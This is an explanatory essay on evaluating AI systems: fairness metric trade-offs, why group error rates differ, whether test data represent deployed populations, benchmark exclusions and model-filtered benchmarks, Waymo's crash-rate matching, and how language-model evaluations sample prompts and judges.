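The theorem rules out equality on all the measures at once, but it doesn't imply that every improvement on one makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always" increase it by another.

Suppose a model works reasonably well for group A, where prevalence is 30%, but no better than chance for group B, where prevalence is 10%. The developer then collects better data on group B.

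| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Precision | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Share flagged | 35% | 50% | 30% |

All four gaps shrink, though three remain, and no group does worse as a result. The trade-off appears when a developer can't make the predictions any better and can only redistribute errors. Something like this probably happened in Amsterdam. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. If the retrained model dropped the weakest flags on non-Dutch applicants, the rest would be right even more often, and the gap in precision would widen.

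Some measures can also be equal across groups at the same time when prevalence differs. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a system can flag the same share of each group with the same precision if its sensitivity in each group is inversely proportional to prevalence. For example, if prevalence is 30% in one group and 20% in the other, sensitivities of 60% and 90% meet this condition. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common measures and found 12 combinations of two or three that can be equal across groups at the same time, but only if none of the other measures is added.

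Exact equality is rarely what an organisation needs. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allow each measure to differ between groups by a set tolerance. For the false positive rate, sensitivity and accuracy, they derive a formula for how much room this leaves:

**share of possible error rates that pass = 4t/d − 4t²/d²**

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 20-point difference in prevalence between groups, 75% of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates pass. With a tolerance of one point, 19% do. Precision makes the problem harder, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it, but a computer search gave similar results. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations passed as long as prevalence differed by less than 20 points.

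This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem that groups can come close to meeting all three conditions only if their prevalences are close or the predictions are nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues measured how close the prevalences need to be.

It may not be possible to build such a model. Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, but their program used the true outcomes to choose people. A success therefore shows that a fair selection exists, though a model might not be able to find it from the available inputs. Some searches failed even with the true outcomes. No selection of any size passed for the results of a German test in Ukraine, where the prevalence was 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones.

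Changing the data so that the groups appear to have the same base rate can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Adding more measures has limits too, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify that a model is fair.

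### Why the best possible model scores differently across groups

A gap in accuracy or sensitivity is unreliable evidence that the developer neglected a group, even when the data are plentiful, correctly labelled and representative. Pfohl and colleagues show this by studying the best possible predictor, a model that gives each person the correct probability of the outcome, given the information available. Even this model usually performs differently across groups.

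Suppose a medical record shows whether a patient's risk of a disease is 10% or 60%, and no other known information would improve the prediction. The model flags everyone with a 60% risk. Most people in group A have a 10% risk, and most in group B have a 60% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a 10% risk | 80% | 20% |
| Share of people with a 60% risk | 20% | 80% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 50% |
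| Accuracy | 84% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 64% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

An auditor who compares accuracy will conclude that the model fails group B, while one who compares sensitivity will conclude that it fails group A. Neither gap comes from a fault in the model. Group B has lower accuracy because more of its members have a 60% risk, and their outcomes are harder to predict than those of people with a 10% risk. Precision is equal only because everyone the model flags has the same risk. Chouldechova notes that even a calibrated score can have different precision in different groups, if people above the threshold in one group tend to have higher scores than those above it in another.

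*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses the same kind of reasoning to argue against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It adds that the problem also arises between men and women, whose reoffending rates differ far more than those of racial groups.

The way the groups differ determines which comparison should show no gap. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple cases. In covariate shift and outcome shift, the recorded characteristics come before the outcome, as smoking comes before lung disease. In label shift and presentation shift, the outcome produces the characteristics, as an infection produces a fever.

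| How the groups differ | Example | Where a comparison should show no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different characteristics, but the same risk for anyone with given characteristics | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally dangerous in both | Among people with the same characteristics |
| Outcome shift: the same characteristics, but different risks | Both groups smoke equally, but one works with asbestos, which the records omit | Among people with the same score, if the model is the best possible for each group |
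| Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same | Flu is more common in one town, with the same symptoms | Among people with the same true outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common but looks different | A rash looks red on light skin and brown or purple on dark skin | Among people with the same score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

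We should therefore expect equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, which many audits require, only under label shift and only from a model that ignores group membership. Even then, a model that uses group membership can be more accurate for both groups. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, half of one group has the outcome and a tenth of the other. Their settings imply that, at a 50% threshold, the best model that ignores group membership has a sensitivity of 72% in both groups. The best model that uses it raises accuracy from 82% to 84% in the first group and from 90% to 93% in the second. But its sensitivity is 84% in the first group and 46% in the second, because it requires stronger evidence to flag someone from a group in which the outcome is rare.

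### Comparing like with like

If a difference in make-up can produce a gap, an evaluator can try to remove that part of the gap. Pfohl and colleagues do this with a weighted evaluation:

1. Choose what to hold constant: the recorded characteristics, the true outcome or the model's score.
2. For each person in the whole population, estimate the probability that someone with the same value belongs to the group under study.
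3. Calculate the metric for the whole population, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract the result from the group's own score.

In the medical example, suppose the two groups are the same size, and group B includes 20% of the people with a 10% risk and 80% of those with a 60% risk. The model is right for 90% of the lower-risk people and 60% of the higher-risk people, so the weighted accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%. Group B's own accuracy is also 66%, so the groups' different mixes of risk explain the whole gap between them. If group B's accuracy had been 60%, six points of the gap would have remained unexplained.

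The method resembles reweighting a test set to match a target population, but the target is one group's make-up and the aim is to explain a gap. The weights are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, whereas methods that divide by a probability can give a few unusual people very large weights.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored group membership, holding the characteristics constant removed the differences under covariate shift, and holding the outcome constant removed them under label shift. Neither worked in general under the other kinds of shift.

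They then used census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal structure here, but the tests still gave some clues. For income, differences in the recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding a person's group to the model improved predictions only a little. For insurance, the characteristics generally did not explain the gaps, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group. An evaluator who finds the second pattern should look for something the records leave out.

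A gap of zero after weighting doesn't prove that the model is good. In the medical example, a model that flags nobody would be right for 90% of people with a low risk and 40% of those with a high risk, which gives an accuracy of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Weighting explains all 30 points of this gap, because the model is equally accurate in both groups for people with the same risk. But the model misses everyone it should flag, and most of those people are in group B. The evaluator should therefore also check whether a better model is possible, for example by training one on more data from group B.

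The comparison is also unreliable when almost everyone in one group has characteristics that are rare in the other, because there are few similar people to compare. Pfohl and colleagues found that holding the characteristics constant in this case removes the gap regardless of its cause.

### When selection defeats the comparison

All of these tests rely on data that represent the people the system will serve. If people's chances of being in the data depend on both their outcome and their group, a model can pass every test on that data and still be wrong about the population.

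In another of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 50% of the people with the outcome and 80% of those without it in one group, but 25% and 80% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, 38% of those selected from the first group have the outcome, compared with only 24% of those selected from the second. A model that fits this data perfectly will predict those percentages as their risks. It will be well calibrated for both groups on a test set drawn in the same way, but it will underestimate the risk of these people in the second group by more than half.

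Selection does less harm when inclusion depends only on recorded characteristics or group membership, because the best model for each group still gives correct probabilities. It also does less harm when inclusion depends only on the outcome. The probabilities will then be wrong, but equally so for people with the same true risk in every group. An evaluator cannot determine from the selected data alone which kind of selection took place. They need to know how the organisation collected the data, or have a sample collected in another way.

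Amsterdam's training data came only from people the city had chosen to investigate. Its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. If they investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of the Dutch cases would have been in order, and non-Dutch applicants would have looked riskier by comparison. That would fit the figures for the first model, where 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. The true difference among all applicants could be smaller or even reversed. This is a conjecture, but the city could have tested it by investigating a random sample of applicants.

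### What adjustment can excuse

Adjusting for the make-up of each group is useful but has critics, because the differences it removes may themselves be unjust. For example, Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk COMPAS rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.72.

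People with longer records do reoffend more, which may innocently explain a large part of the disparity. But if the police stop and arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, adjusting for prior offences leaves part of the injustice out of the measured bias. Chouldechova raises a related doubt about the outcome itself. In the figures she cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the comparison of error rates may be misleading too.

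Prevalence can also depend on how a system classifies people. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models it as the result of choices people make partly in response to their classification. If careful applicants in one group expect to be investigated anyway, they have less reason to be careful, so the system helps create the difference in prevalence that later seems to justify its error rates.

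Pfohl and colleagues accept much of this. They assume in their analysis that predicting the recorded outcome as accurately as possible serves fairness, but they warn against taking that for granted. They also leave open when it is justified to control for a difference that results from inequality.

A developer can use the adjusted gap to help decide whether to repair the model, while the unadjusted gap shows who bears the errors. In the medical example, the model wrongly flags 64% of the healthy people in group B, and they undergo the same unnecessary tests whether or not the group's make-up explains that rate. An evaluator should publish both gaps and say which characteristics the adjusted one holds constant. Adding the characteristics one at a time also helps, because a reader who accepts age as a reason for a gap but rejects arrest records can then see how much each one changes the gap.

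Some objections don't concern differences between groups. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check before the pilot began. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The same objection would have applied to a model with identical error rates for every group.

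## Testing whether the evaluation data match the deployed population

A group's test score applies to the people a system will serve only if their cases resemble those in the test set. Developers often claim this resemblance by calling their data "representative", and the EU AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems. But the word has several meanings, and a test set can be representative in one sense but not in another.

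### Three meanings of "representative"

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of "representative sample", one of which was merely praise for the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied their list to AI. Three meanings matter most for an evaluation:

- the test set has the same proportions of each group as the target population;
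- it has enough cases of every group to score each one separately;
- it covers all the conditions in which the system will operate.

Suppose a health service tests a skin-cancer model on 1,000 photographs, and 2% of its patients belong to group C. A random sample of patients has roughly the right proportions, but only about 20 people from group C. A sample of 500 from group C and 500 from everyone else measures both groups well, but its overall average doesn't represent the service's patients because group C is overrepresented. Either sample can also miss a whole type of photograph. If one photograph in 2,000 comes from a mobile clinic with poor lighting, 61% of random samples of 1,000 will contain none from that clinic.

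Most people who build AI datasets aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, and 32 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. Coverage was a goal in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while a miniature of the population was a goal in only 14% and 31%. Ten of the NeurIPS papers claimed that their data were representative without giving a reason. A dataset built for coverage can be excellent for finding weaknesses, but an average score on it doesn't estimate accuracy in any particular population.

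Meeting all three standards takes a lot of data. One project tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It could balance only one characteristic at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

The problem of unrepresentative evaluation data became widely known through face analysis. In 2018, "Gender Shades" reported that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one well-known face benchmark and 86% of another, and it introduced a balanced benchmark. Since 2019, NIST has reported error rates by sex, age and country of birth in its tests of face-recognition software.

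### Choosing the population and the reference

An evaluator can compare a test set with its target population in five steps:

1. State the target population and the unit the evaluation counts, such as people, visits or calls.
2. Find a reference that describes this population, such as a census, a disease registry or usage logs.
3. Compare the test set with the reference, first one characteristic at a time and then all together.
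4. Look for conditions that have no test cases.
5. Reweight the test cases to match the reference.

None of these steps needs labels for the deployed cases, so they cost much less than a new test.

The unit of measurement, such as customers or calls, can matter as much as the population. In the earlier example, the test set has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the system is right for 95% of A and 60% of B. Suppose a company drew this test set from its customer list, and 10% of its customers belong to group B. If each of them calls nine times as often as a customer from group A, half of all calls come from group B. The test set then has the same share of each group as the customer list, but the system's accuracy on calls is 77.5%, which is 14 points lower than the 91.5% measured on the test set.

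Researchers usually recruit convenient schools or districts and argue afterwards that they resemble the rest of the population. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) cites a review of 273 social experiments, only 7 of which had selected their sites at random. Tipton recommends listing the population first, then recruiting sites to match it.

Every reference dataset has gaps. A census counts residents, who may not be the people who use the service. A registry lists only people with a diagnosis. Usage logs, including a language model's logged prompts, leave out people who gave up because the system didn't work for them. Records of past decisions may contain only the cases someone chose to examine, as Amsterdam's did.

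The comparison should include missing values, because a system has to handle them too. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of artificial patients for AI agents that look for overdue care. In a reference set of operational records, race was unknown for 65% of patients and language for 64%. The benchmark's fields were much cleaner, yet only 13% of its rows had enough information to act on, compared with 30% in the reference set.

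The team's existing quality checks didn't detect these faults. A deliberately unrealistic version of the benchmark still scored above the minimum on one of the two sets of checks. Two revisions made the patients' records fuller and more varied, which can make data look more realistic to their designers, but the revised benchmark resembled the operational records less. The average difference on the team's measure rose from 9.7 to 30.7.

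### Measuring the difference

For a single characteristic, a common measure is the standardised difference:

**standardised difference = (mean in the test set − mean in the reference) / standard deviation**

Dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation puts age, blood pressure and yes-or-no characteristics on the same scale. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the mean is the share of people who have it. Analysts often look more closely at any difference above 0.1. The share of group B in the half-and-half population differs from its share in the test set by 0.97 standard deviations.

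A list of individual differences between the evaluation data and the deployed population can be hard to combine into an overall comparison. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) developed a model that diagnoses blood clots in leg veins and tested it on three other groups of patients.

| | Development sample | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
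|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Patients with cancer | 6% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| One calf at least 3 cm larger | 43% | 41% | 30% | 24% |
| Abnormal D-dimer (a blood test) | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Study 3 has almost the same share of clots as the development sample, but the share of patients with a swollen calf differs by 0.41 standard deviations. Study 1 has fewer clots but otherwise similar patients. To decide which study is closer to the development sample overall, Debray and colleagues trained a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts which sample a patient came from. Its inputs are whether the patient had a clot and the characteristics that the clot model uses.

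If the samples are alike, the membership model does no better than chance, and its AUROC is about 0.5. The AUROC for Study 1 was 0.56, which means that its patients were nearly indistinguishable from those in the development sample. A good result in that study shows that the clot model works on new patients similar to those it was developed on. The other two studies are a harder test because their patients were easier to distinguish from the development sample. The clot model performed adequately in all three.

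An evaluator can use the same method to tell test cases from deployed cases, leaving out the outcome if the deployed cases have no labels. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used. *Advancing Evidence Generation in Biomedical Research* (2026) lists random forests and deep learning among the options, and summarises the result as the variance of the probabilities, which is zero if every case gets the same probability. The final check needs cases the classifier was not trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training cases and separate them even when the two populations are identical.

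The choice of classifier also matters. Suppose a test set contains only younger men and older women, in equal numbers, while the deployed population has equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and age. Both groups are half male and half older, so comparing sex and age separately shows no difference. A logistic regression that only adds the effects of sex and age has an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that can combine them reaches 0.75 because older men and younger women, who make up half the deployed population, are missing from the test set.

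A high AUROC isn't always a problem. If every test photograph is from last year, the date separates the samples perfectly but may have no effect on errors. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't rule out differences in features that nobody recorded. In the half-and-half example, a classifier given each person's group has an AUROC of 0.70. The difference in group proportions matters only because the system serves group B much worse.

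### Conditions with no test cases

Tipton uses the term "coverage error" for a part of the population that has no similar cases in the sample. Tipton also proposed an index of how well a study generalises, which *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes. The analyst estimates each case's probability of being in the study, divides the probabilities into bins, and compares the two populations' shares of each bin:

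**index = sum over bins of √(share of the target population in the bin × share of the sample in the bin)**

The index is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the populations don't overlap. Under Tipton's guideline, a value above 0.9 indicates high generalisability and a value below 0.5 indicates that generalising would be very difficult.

With groups A and B as the bins, the index for the 900/100 test set is √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), or 0.89. That is almost in the best category, although the accuracy is wrong by 14 points. If the test set had nobody from group B, the index would still be √(0.5 × 1), or 0.71, even though half the population would have no test cases. Tipton designed the index for experiments on treatment effects, and there is no reason to expect the same cut-offs to work for an AI system's accuracy.

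The evaluator therefore needs to look directly for conditions with no test cases. The evaluator lists the conditions that could affect errors, such as device, language, time of day and setting, and counts the test cases for each realistic combination. When there are too many combinations to list, the evaluator can use the membership probabilities. The 2021 review suggests calculating the share of the target population whose probabilities fall outside the sample's 5th to 95th percentile range. If the sample matched the population perfectly, that share would be about 10%.

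### Reweighting and its cost

Once every condition has some test cases, the evaluator can correct the proportions:

**weight of a group = its share of the target population / its share of the test set**

For the half-and-half population, each person in group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each person in group B gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The 855 correct answers for group A then count as 475, and the 60 for group B count as 300, which gives the 77.5% accuracy calculated earlier for that population.

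The cost is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 100 people. A standard formula expresses this as an effective sample size:

**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights**

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360, so the 1,000 cases contain about as much information as 360 drawn from the target population. The formula is approximate because it ignores how much the results vary within each group. The true standard error of the corrected accuracy is 2.5 percentage points. A test set with 500 people from each group would have a standard error of 1.2 points and need no weights. With only ten people from group B among the 1,000, the effective sample size would be about 40.

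When the populations differ in many characteristics, the membership classifier can supply the weights. Each test case gets a weight equal to the odds that it came from the deployed data, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. The method also works for measures that aren't simple averages. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues use these weights to separate two reasons why a model ranks patients less well in a new sample: the mix of patients is different, or the relationships the model learned don't hold there.

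Weighting cannot make up for cases missing from the sample, because it only multiplies existing results. If the test set has nobody from group B, the weighting formula divides by zero. If each group makes up half the deployed population and accuracy for group A is 95%, group A contributes 47.5 points to overall accuracy. Group B could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the true overall accuracy is between 47.5% and 97.5%.

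When a group's evaluation data lack a condition found in deployment, like the older cameras mentioned earlier, the gap is harder to notice because the corrected score will look complete and have an ordinary interval. The only remedy is to collect the missing cases. Tipton's method is to divide the population into strata of similar units before the study begins and recruit from every stratum.

### A break-even value for excluded cases

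Sometimes the missing cases are out of reach, but an evaluator still has to decide whether a benchmark's winner would win in the full population. Suppose the benchmark excludes a share W of the target cases. For any metric that averages over cases:

**lead in the full population = (1 − W) × lead on the kept cases + W × lead on the excluded cases**

Let c be the amount by which the lead shrinks between the kept cases and the excluded ones. The right-hand side then simplifies to the lead on the kept cases minus W × c, so the ranking reverses if

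**c > lead on the kept cases / W**

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, calls the right-hand side the break-even value. If a system leads by 2 points and the benchmark excludes 40% of cases, the value is 2 / 0.4, or 5 points. The system loses overall if its lead shrinks by more than 5 points on the excluded cases, that is, if its rival leads by more than 3 points there. If the rival leads by exactly 3, the two systems tie overall: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

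Calculating the break-even value requires no labels for the excluded cases, but judging whether a 5-point change is plausible requires outside knowledge or labels for a sample of those cases. A 2-point lead with 5% of cases excluded has a break-even value of 40 points, so it is hard to overturn.

Li used this approach to audit ten widely used benchmarks for knowledge graphs, academic citations, product recommendations and web search. Seven exclude between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were built to evaluate, and six of those exclude more than half. The percentages aren't comparable, because one benchmark counts papers and another counts pairs of customers and products. Li couldn't calculate a share for the other three, one of which came from a 2013 database that nobody distributes any more.

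Five of the ten benchmarks Li chose have restrictions that their documentation omits or describes wrongly. For example, a citation benchmark tests a 2019 paper only if it has at least six references to other papers in the dataset. A user would have no reason to suspect that papers with few references are missing. Li chose the ten because researchers use them often, so they aren't a random sample.

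Large exclusions don't necessarily change how models rank against each other. Li could test this on one benchmark, WN18RR, because its source, the dictionary database WordNet, still contains the word meanings that the benchmark left out. WN18RR asks a model to fill in missing links between word meanings by ranking the possible answers. Li trained five models and a simple popularity rule on the wider data, then compared all 15 pairs with and without the excluded answers.

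Only one pair of models switched order. DistMult's AUROC was 0.0057 higher than ConvE's on the benchmark's own candidates, but ConvE's was 0.0104 higher when every candidate was included. The benchmark had left out an average of 63% of the candidates for each question, so the break-even value was 0.0090. The actual change was 0.0253.

Li gives several reasons to treat this reversal with caution:

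- The intervals made no allowance for testing 15 pairs.
- DistMult's original lead was clearly above zero in only two of five training runs.
- The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded meanings to have as many recorded links as the kept ones, so it depends on how many rare meanings the target population includes.
- DistMult stayed ahead on mean reciprocal rank, a common metric for such tasks, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer.

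The break-even formula doesn't apply to mean reciprocal rank when a benchmark removes possible answers from each question. A model can score higher than another on both the kept answers and the removed answers but score lower when they are combined, much as a ranking by AUROC can reverse when groups are merged.

### Benchmarks that models helped to filter

Some developers of language-model benchmarks make a test harder by discarding questions that a panel of existing models can answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models got right. This filtering changes the population of questions in a way that depends on which models are on the panel.

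If four of the other seven models answered a question correctly, the benchmark removes the question when the eighth model also gets it right, bringing the total to five, and keeps it otherwise. So among questions where a model's own answer is decisive, the benchmark keeps only those the model got wrong. Li proves that taking part in the filtering can never raise a model's score on the remaining questions, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

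To measure the penalty, Li simulated random panels from stored model answers. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the penalty was 4.1 points with eight models and 0.4 with 96. The penalty with eight models was still 1.2 points when the scored answers came from a different prompt format than the answers used for filtering.

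Models outside the panel can also score lower if they belong to the same family as a panel member. On BigCodeBench, when four of the eight panel models came from one family, other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than they would have with a more varied panel.

The evidence from the real MMLU-Pro is less clear. Li had stored answers from five of the eight models used to filter its questions. On the MMLU questions that survived, those five models scored 1.7 points lower than systems of similar overall ability that had no part in the filtering. No ranking reversal between these two groups was large enough to be reliable. When Li added 79 descendants of the filter models, 36 reliable reversals appeared, and in every one the system that fell behind was descended from Llama 2, the family that supplied half the filter models. But MMLU-Pro's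 developers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the filter models may not be responsible for the whole effect. Many of the weaker systems also scored close to chance on these questions, so small differences could easily change their order.

Buyers who compare models on a filtered benchmark should find out which models were on the panel, so they can give less weight to a narrow loss by one of those models or a close relative.

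### Whether rankings transfer better than scores

One defence of benchmarks is that models' rankings usually carry over to new data, even though their scores may not. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, takes this view, although he also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The argument is plausible because if new photographs are darker than the old ones, for example, every model will probably do worse, and the best model may well still rank first.

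Several teams have tested many models on data like their training data and on data from a new source. They found that models with higher accuracy on the first also tend to have higher accuracy on the second, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Where this pattern holds, a buyer who needs only the best available model could use a benchmark whose population doesn't match the deployed one.

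However, the pattern describes an average over all the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the pattern fails. They trained 710 to 4,200 models on each task and recorded which new cases each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of the new cases, of a given size, in which the models with the best scores on familiar data did worst. They checked the result with models that were not used in the search.

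| Task | Source of the new data | New cases | Largest subset with a reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding abnormalities on chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 77% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 47% |
| Detecting tumours on tissue slides | Another hospital | 146,722 | 41% |
| Recognising everyday objects | Another photograph collection | 2,656 | 30% |
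| Detecting tumours on tissue slides | A second new hospital | 129,838 | 27% |
| Recognising wild animals | A camera in another place | 6,122 | 25% |
| Recognising drawn objects | Sketches | 3,929 | 6% |

"Reversed" here means a correlation of −0.3 or lower between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the new cases and −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain lung lining conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

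These percentages need careful reading because the algorithm chose the cases to produce a reversal. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The final check used new models but the same images the algorithm had searched, so it shows that many models share the same weakness, not that any real hospital has a mix of patients like the selected subset. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal, since the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

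Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the new images that looked least like the training images, and the usual ranking generally held for those images. The reversals depend on how an image's features relate to its correct label, which a comparison of images alone can't measure. A test set could therefore pass the membership check and still give the wrong ranking for some patients.

General-purpose models may behave differently. When the researchers tested vision-language models without training them on the tasks, the rankings held even in the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't take this as proof of robustness, because either neither dataset was familiar to these models in the usual sense, or the models may have seen both during training.

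Leaderboard rankings are a reasonable guide when the evaluation and deployed populations are broadly similar and the lead is large. If a buyer serves an unusual population, rankings are a poor substitute for group scores, and a few hundred labelled cases from that population would be better evidence than a leaderboard.

### Matching human crash rates to the roads robotaxis drive

Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless taxis with that of human drivers. The taxis spend more of their time in busy districts and late at night than most drivers do, so the ordinary human crash rate reflects a different mix of driving. The analyst therefore reweights the human data to match where and when the taxis drive, rather than reweighting the taxis' results.

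Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all Waymo employees, divided three counties into map cells with an average area of 1.27 square kilometres. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell from police reports and traffic counts, then weighted the cells by 21.9 million miles of driverless travel:

**matched human crash rate = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)**

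Matching raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles County, the effect ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. Comparisons without matching would usually have made the taxis look worse than they were.

The time of day matters too. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that 1.5% of human drivers' miles fall between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are several times the average, and that the share for Waymo's taxis is about four times as large. Suppose the crash rate in those hours is five times the rate during the rest of the day. The overall rate is then 1.06 times the rest-of-day rate if 1.5% of miles fall in those hours, and 1.24 times if 6% do. The difference in hours alone raises the overall rate by 17%.

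The 2026 analysis matched human driving by place, hour and day of the week. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer crashes with injuries than expected at the matched human rate. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 of the 359, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on having the right human rate for those hours.

Waymo conducted the studies of its own cars, and the adjustments mostly favour the company, but they are too small to explain the cars' lower crash rate. Quartz (2026) reports that over 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. If the human rate were overstated by 47%, the largest adjustment in the 2024 study, the reduction would still be about 91%. According to Waymo, fatal crashes alone are still too rare for a direct comparison.

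More miles of the same kind won't fix some limits of the matching. Police reports can give the wrong location for a crash, and official traffic data don't count every small road, so Chen and colleagues used fairly large cells. The weights also match miles, not drivers, so the human rate includes people who were drunk or tired. That comparison is right if the taxis replace the current mix of drivers, but not for a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional.

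The result also applies only to the kinds of trips Waymo already makes, on urban roads it has mapped in advance. To estimate what would happen if its cars did all the driving in Los Angeles County, an analyst would have to weight Waymo's crashes by the miles people drive. In the 2024 data, Waymo's cars covered only part of the county, so weighting could not supply a crash rate for the rest.

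## Whose prompts and judgments language-model evaluations count

Waymo could match its taxis' miles to human miles because police reports and traffic counts show where crashes happen, and people mostly agree on what a crash is. But outsiders rarely know what people ask a chatbot, and people disagree about which of two answers is better. An evaluation of a language model therefore uses a sample of prompts to represent the model's uses and a sample of judges, whether people or other models, to represent its users.

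Either the sample of prompts or the sample of judgments can determine which model wins. Suppose Model X beats Model Y on 65% of programming questions but on only 46% of everything else. X wins 51% of all comparisons if 26% of the prompts concern programming, but only 46% if 2% do.

Both shares are realistic. Programming made up 25.78% of prompts in mid-2025 on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid a broad panel of people to chat with models about anything they liked, and only 2.4% of the conversations were requests for technical assistance. The two classifications differ, so the comparison is rough.

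### Where benchmark prompts come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences found 2,189 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All questions came from readily available data (convenience sampling) | 12.3% |
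| Some questions came from convenience sampling | another 27.0% |
| At least some questions came from random sampling | 17.1% |
| All questions came from random sampling | 7.0% |
| The test used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The authors compared results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

One passage of the review gives 27.0% as the total for convenience sampling, so the combined figure of 39.3% may be too high. The experts' classifications also involved judgment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

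Convenience sampling can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers.

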